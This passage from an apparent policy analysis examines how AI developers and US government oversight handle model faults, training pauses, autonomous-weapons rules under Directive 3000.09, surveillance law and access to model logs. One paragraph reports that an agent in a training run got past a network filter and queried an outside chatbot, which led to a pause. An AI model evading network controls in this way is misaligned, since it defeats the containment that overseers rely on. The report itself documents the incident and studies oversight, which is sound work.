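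**Open weights.** The developer can publish a warning and a corrected model, but it doesn't know who holds the old one and can't switch off any copy. The corrected weights don't include changes a customer has made by retraining the old model, so that customer has to repeat its training on them and test the result. A customer with skilled engineers can try to correct the fault itself without waiting for the developer. Whoever accredits the customer's system still has to approve the change.

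The fastest remedy in all five environments is to change the model's access or permissions rather than the model itself. Even at an air-gapped site, an administrator can take minutes to remove the password from the shared folder, revoke the model's right to log in, or require a person to approve each change. An isolated customer mainly needs to hear about the fault, but none of the duties in the table clearly requires a developer to warn customers elsewhere about behaviour it has seen in its commercial service.

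A contract could add that duty. The developer would have to notify each operator or integrator within a few days, and they would have to notify every agency that runs the model. A warning might help attackers if it leaked before a repair was ready, so the first notice could be confidential. The Pentagon may be able to arrange this through a working group that it planned to set up. OpenAI wrote in March that the group would include leading AI companies, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff.

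### Whether the 2026 pauses reached government customers

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI said the pause didn't extend to all "customer-facing products" and gave no sign that government customers lost anything they already used, though later models may have reached them more slowly.

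OpenAI worded its September pause more broadly. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a model, so the pause, read literally, could have stopped customers' agents as well as OpenAI's own. News reports mostly described it as a pause in training.

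OpenAI continued to sell to governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access US government* describes a 27-month agreement that began on 1 October, days after the pause, and promises every verified government body access to Daybreak Blue, a model for finding software vulnerabilities. The announcement doesn't mention the pause. In a matching announcement, the GSA, which buys for federal agencies, offers half-price use of ChatGPT models, including in FedRAMP-authorised environments, on terms meant "to help safeguard government data".

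The pause probably applied to OpenAI's internal work, since it would be odd to start that agreement while cutting off the same customers' tools. This is an inference from a sales announcement. There appears to be no public statement on whether the pause reached Azure Government or the Pentagon's classified networks. It is also unclear whether any government network was running a model that OpenAI counted among its most capable. The newest GPT models in Azure Government were from the older GPT-5.6 family.

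In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic responded to its own incidents by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The request wouldn't cover an agency that uses Claude Gov for its ordinary work, because that agency isn't testing an unreleased model.

To extend the September pause to Microsoft's government regions, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to act. On the Pentagon's classified networks, OpenAI might have been able to disable tools through its own safeguards. But then a supplier would have been interrupting military work, which is what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. It isn't clear from the published parts of OpenAI's agreement whether such a safety pause would be allowed.

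## Who checks lawful use inside the US government

When a developer accepts a lawful-use term, only the law and the agency's own policies limit what officials may do with the model. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made such terms its standard. Rules cover both uses that Anthropic wanted to forbid, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but they permit much of what Anthropic objected to. Most of the people who enforce these rules don't routinely see what anyone types into a model.

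### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The main rule on weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the Pentagon to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban these weapons or define "appropriate". In March 2026, Senator Warren's office asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate and whether he planned to change the rule.

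Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a tank model does not. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model and the valley.

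The Pentagon may build such a drone if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official at the first review is the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael.

The reviewers must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will stop an attack or request instructions if it can't stay within the time and area its commander intended. Before the weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

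Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles and drones. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The rule on human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the officials who would have reviewed the weapon don't check compliance.

Most military uses of a language model probably fall outside the senior review too. The directive classes finding, tracking and prioritising possible targets as semi-autonomous work if an operator decides which ones to attack. Claude's work in Maven, where it helped identify potential targets, would count as semi-autonomous if an operator made each of those decisions. The directive sets no minimum time for making them.

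The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network without human approval. It binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

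### The rewrite of the directive

The Pentagon can change the directive without Congress. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed on 3 September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

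Updating the directive need not loosen it. Trump wanted AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

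Other Pentagon documents suggest the rules will loosen. In April, without telling the public, the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition describes a shift from current practice, in which a human starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the text, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

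A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That may well be true today, since the doctrine's passages on autonomy come from a chapter about the future. Although the doctrine isn't classified, the only edition now available to the public dates from 2018, so a company that agrees to follow Pentagon policy may not be able to read all of it.

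Hegseth is also planning a military command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines.

### What surveillance law covers

Three sets of rules impose most of the limits on government surveillance of Americans. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026), a brief filed in support of Anthropic, explains what each set covers and where the two civil-liberties groups think it fails.

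The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a judge's warrant to search someone. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment doesn't protect some records that people share with a third party, such as a bank. The court narrowed that exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) by requiring a warrant for seven days of location records from a phone company.

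The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates wiretaps and several other kinds of surveillance for intelligence purposes. Section 702 of the act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. ACLU and CDT put the number of targets at nearly 300,000. The government also collects messages from Americans who are in touch with those targets, keeps them for years and lets analysts search them without a warrant.

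Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence work that falls outside FISA, including much collection abroad. No court approves this collection in advance. It also picks up Americans' data, because their messages often pass through foreign networks or sit on foreign servers.

### Data bought from brokers

None of these rules clearly stops an agency from buying the same information. Data brokers gather location records and browsing histories from phone apps, websites and other sources, then sell them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data held by communications companies, but it doesn't mention brokers.

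The Pentagon has used this gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States and keeps it in a separate database, which its analysts can search with only internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.

Pentagon agencies argue that *Carpenter* doesn't apply to data that anyone can buy. The Pentagon's intelligence manual also counts information available "by subscription or purchase" as publicly available. Staff may deliberately collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe that one of the department's functions requires it.

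The government's reading of *Carpenter* is open to challenge. The Supreme Court worried that officials could easily reconstruct a person's past movements from a database that covered everyone, and they can do the same with a purchased database. But the phone company in *Carpenter* had to hand over its records, whereas a broker sells them willingly. The Supreme Court had not settled whether *Carpenter* applies to purchased data when ACLU and CDT filed their brief in March 2026.

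Amodei's warning about combining purchased records also applies to phone trails without names. According to the brief, AI can link the phones to names faster than any human analyst and add information from other records.

Trump's June memorandum prohibits the use of AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people", according to Broadband Breakfast. This ban adds little protection where the government considers the surveillance lawful. OpenAI's amended contract is stricter on this point because it expressly covers purchased data.

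### Who can see a model's logs

On a classified network, the agency holds any record of prompts and answers. The table shows which of the people who enforce these rules could read it.

| Who checks | Main powers | Access to a model's logs on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | Review new weapons and advise commanders | Only if their command shows them |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Approves test plans for major weapons and sets rules for collecting data after they enter service | Data from weapons it oversees, but probably not an analyst's everyday prompts |
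| Inspectors general | Audit agencies and investigate complaints | Yes, if the agency kept the logs and nobody blocks the investigation |
| The surveillance court | Approves surveillance under FISA | Only what the government submits |
| Congressional committees | Write laws, set budgets, hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Only if the executive hands them over |

Military lawyers are closest to the work and have the clearances to examine it. Under Directive 3000.09, they must review a weapon's legality before formal development and again before it enters service. Neither review covers how a unit later uses a language model to choose targets, so the lawyers depend on commanders to consult them.

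Military lawyers may also have less time and influence than they used to. In a letter of 25 March from Senator Warner's office (2026), six Democratic senators complained of the "routine sidelining of military attorneys" during lethal operations in Latin America. In September Hegseth told the armed forces to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a simple jammer, but it would be very short for a weapon that uses a new AI model to pick its targets.

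Warren's letter accuses Hegseth of decimating the offices that work to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. Those offices would be among the most likely to notice if a model repeatedly suggested the wrong buildings as targets.

The test office sees more of how a weapon behaves. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to use technology and data that the relevant staff can audit. If the Pentagon replaced the model inside an autonomous weapon with a very different one, the weapon might need new tests and a new senior review. A general-purpose model that an analyst consults isn't normally a weapon, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

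An inspector general is the official most likely to obtain a complete set of logs, because the law gives inspectors general access to their own agency's records. The Defence Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing a matter that involves sensitive plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. Inspectors general also have far too few staff to read ordinary traffic, so they usually need a complaint. The analyst who typed the prompts may be the only person with reason to make one.

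The surveillance court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. For Section 702, it approves general procedures, not individual targets. Its judges could ask how analysts use AI to search the messages collected under those procedures. They have no role when an agency buys data, because FISA doesn't require the agency to get the court's approval.

Congress has the widest powers but relies heavily on the executive for information. Although Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, he and his colleagues had to ask OpenAI, AWS, xAI and other companies which models they had supplied to the Pentagon and at which classification levels. As members of the minority party, the senators can't issue a subpoena on their own.

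They also asked whether a company's cleared engineers could alert uncleared managers to misuse, when the company would report unlawful use to Congress, and whether its contract limited such reports. An engineer on the network may be the only outsider who sees a breach, so if the contract barred the company from telling Congress, the committees would have to rely on the agency to report itself.

Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required AI services that write proprietary software for the department to let designated authorities "audit and monitor their use", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Project teams must also record which models and versions they used. There appears to be no similar published rule for models that help to analyse intelligence or propose targets.

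### The draft contract clause and the defence bill

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to write the lawful-use standard into its contracts by proposing a clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let agencies use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted. It would also have overridden a seller's terms, including terms the government had already accepted, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). A developer's usage policy would then have had almost no force in sales through GSA.

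GSA published a much narrower version on 17 June, which Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes as a clause on protecting government data in large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence and added a requirement for written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause. The clause was still a proposal in July, and it is unclear whether GSA has adopted it. The clause would not directly change the Pentagon's own agreements for classified networks.

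Trump's June memorandum may affect those agreements more. It tells national security agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" the agencies' AI systems. If the Pentagon applied this strictly, OpenAI might have to give up control of its safety stack. The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies.

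In Congress, Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would help the Pentagon adopt autonomous weapons. It would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If the command tested its own weapons without outside supervision, the people who wanted a weapon would also judge whether it was ready. Only the Senate version included the provision, and in the autumn it was unclear whether the final law would.

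Congress appears not to have enacted a limit on either of the two disputed uses.

### Elected officials or suppliers

There are good arguments for the Pentagon's view that elected government should set the limits. Voters can remove a president or a senator but not the head of an AI company. A law would also bind every agency whatever model it used, whereas Anthropic's terms never applied to GPT or Gemini. Companies also change their rules, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it dropped its ban on military use.

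In practice, however, the executive branch sets most of the detailed limits and can rewrite them. In the same June memorandum, Trump revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions on national security AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. If a developer agreed to lawful use in May, the permitted uses of its model could have expanded by July without a vote in Congress.

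The executive also interprets the law, sometimes in secret. The ACLU and CDT cite a statute that let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials secretly decided that this covered the records of virtually every phone call in the United States, and the NSA collected them on that basis for nearly a decade. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping programme as lawful, and the public saw their reasoning only years later.

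Courts can correct such a reading only if a case reaches them, and a person whose movements a model had reconstructed from purchased data would probably never find out. Someone who does sue over secret surveillance must first show that the government probably spied on them, which is hard when the evidence is classified. Even if they can show this with public evidence, the government can argue that the case would expose state secrets and ask the judge to dismiss it.

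The six senators took a middle position, writing that "ultimate responsibility" for binding rules rests with Congress and that companies could reasonably insist on their own controls in the meantime. That division of work is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting violations, because a developer usually can't read the logs on a classified network either.

Congress could deal with this without giving suppliers any say over operations. It could require agencies to keep the prompts and answers from models used for surveillance or targeting, and let inspectors general read them at any time on the same network. The Pentagon might object that foreign spies would target the archive and that officers would hesitate to use a tool that recorded every question. Both objections have merit, though the Pentagon has already accepted monitoring for the AI that writes its software.
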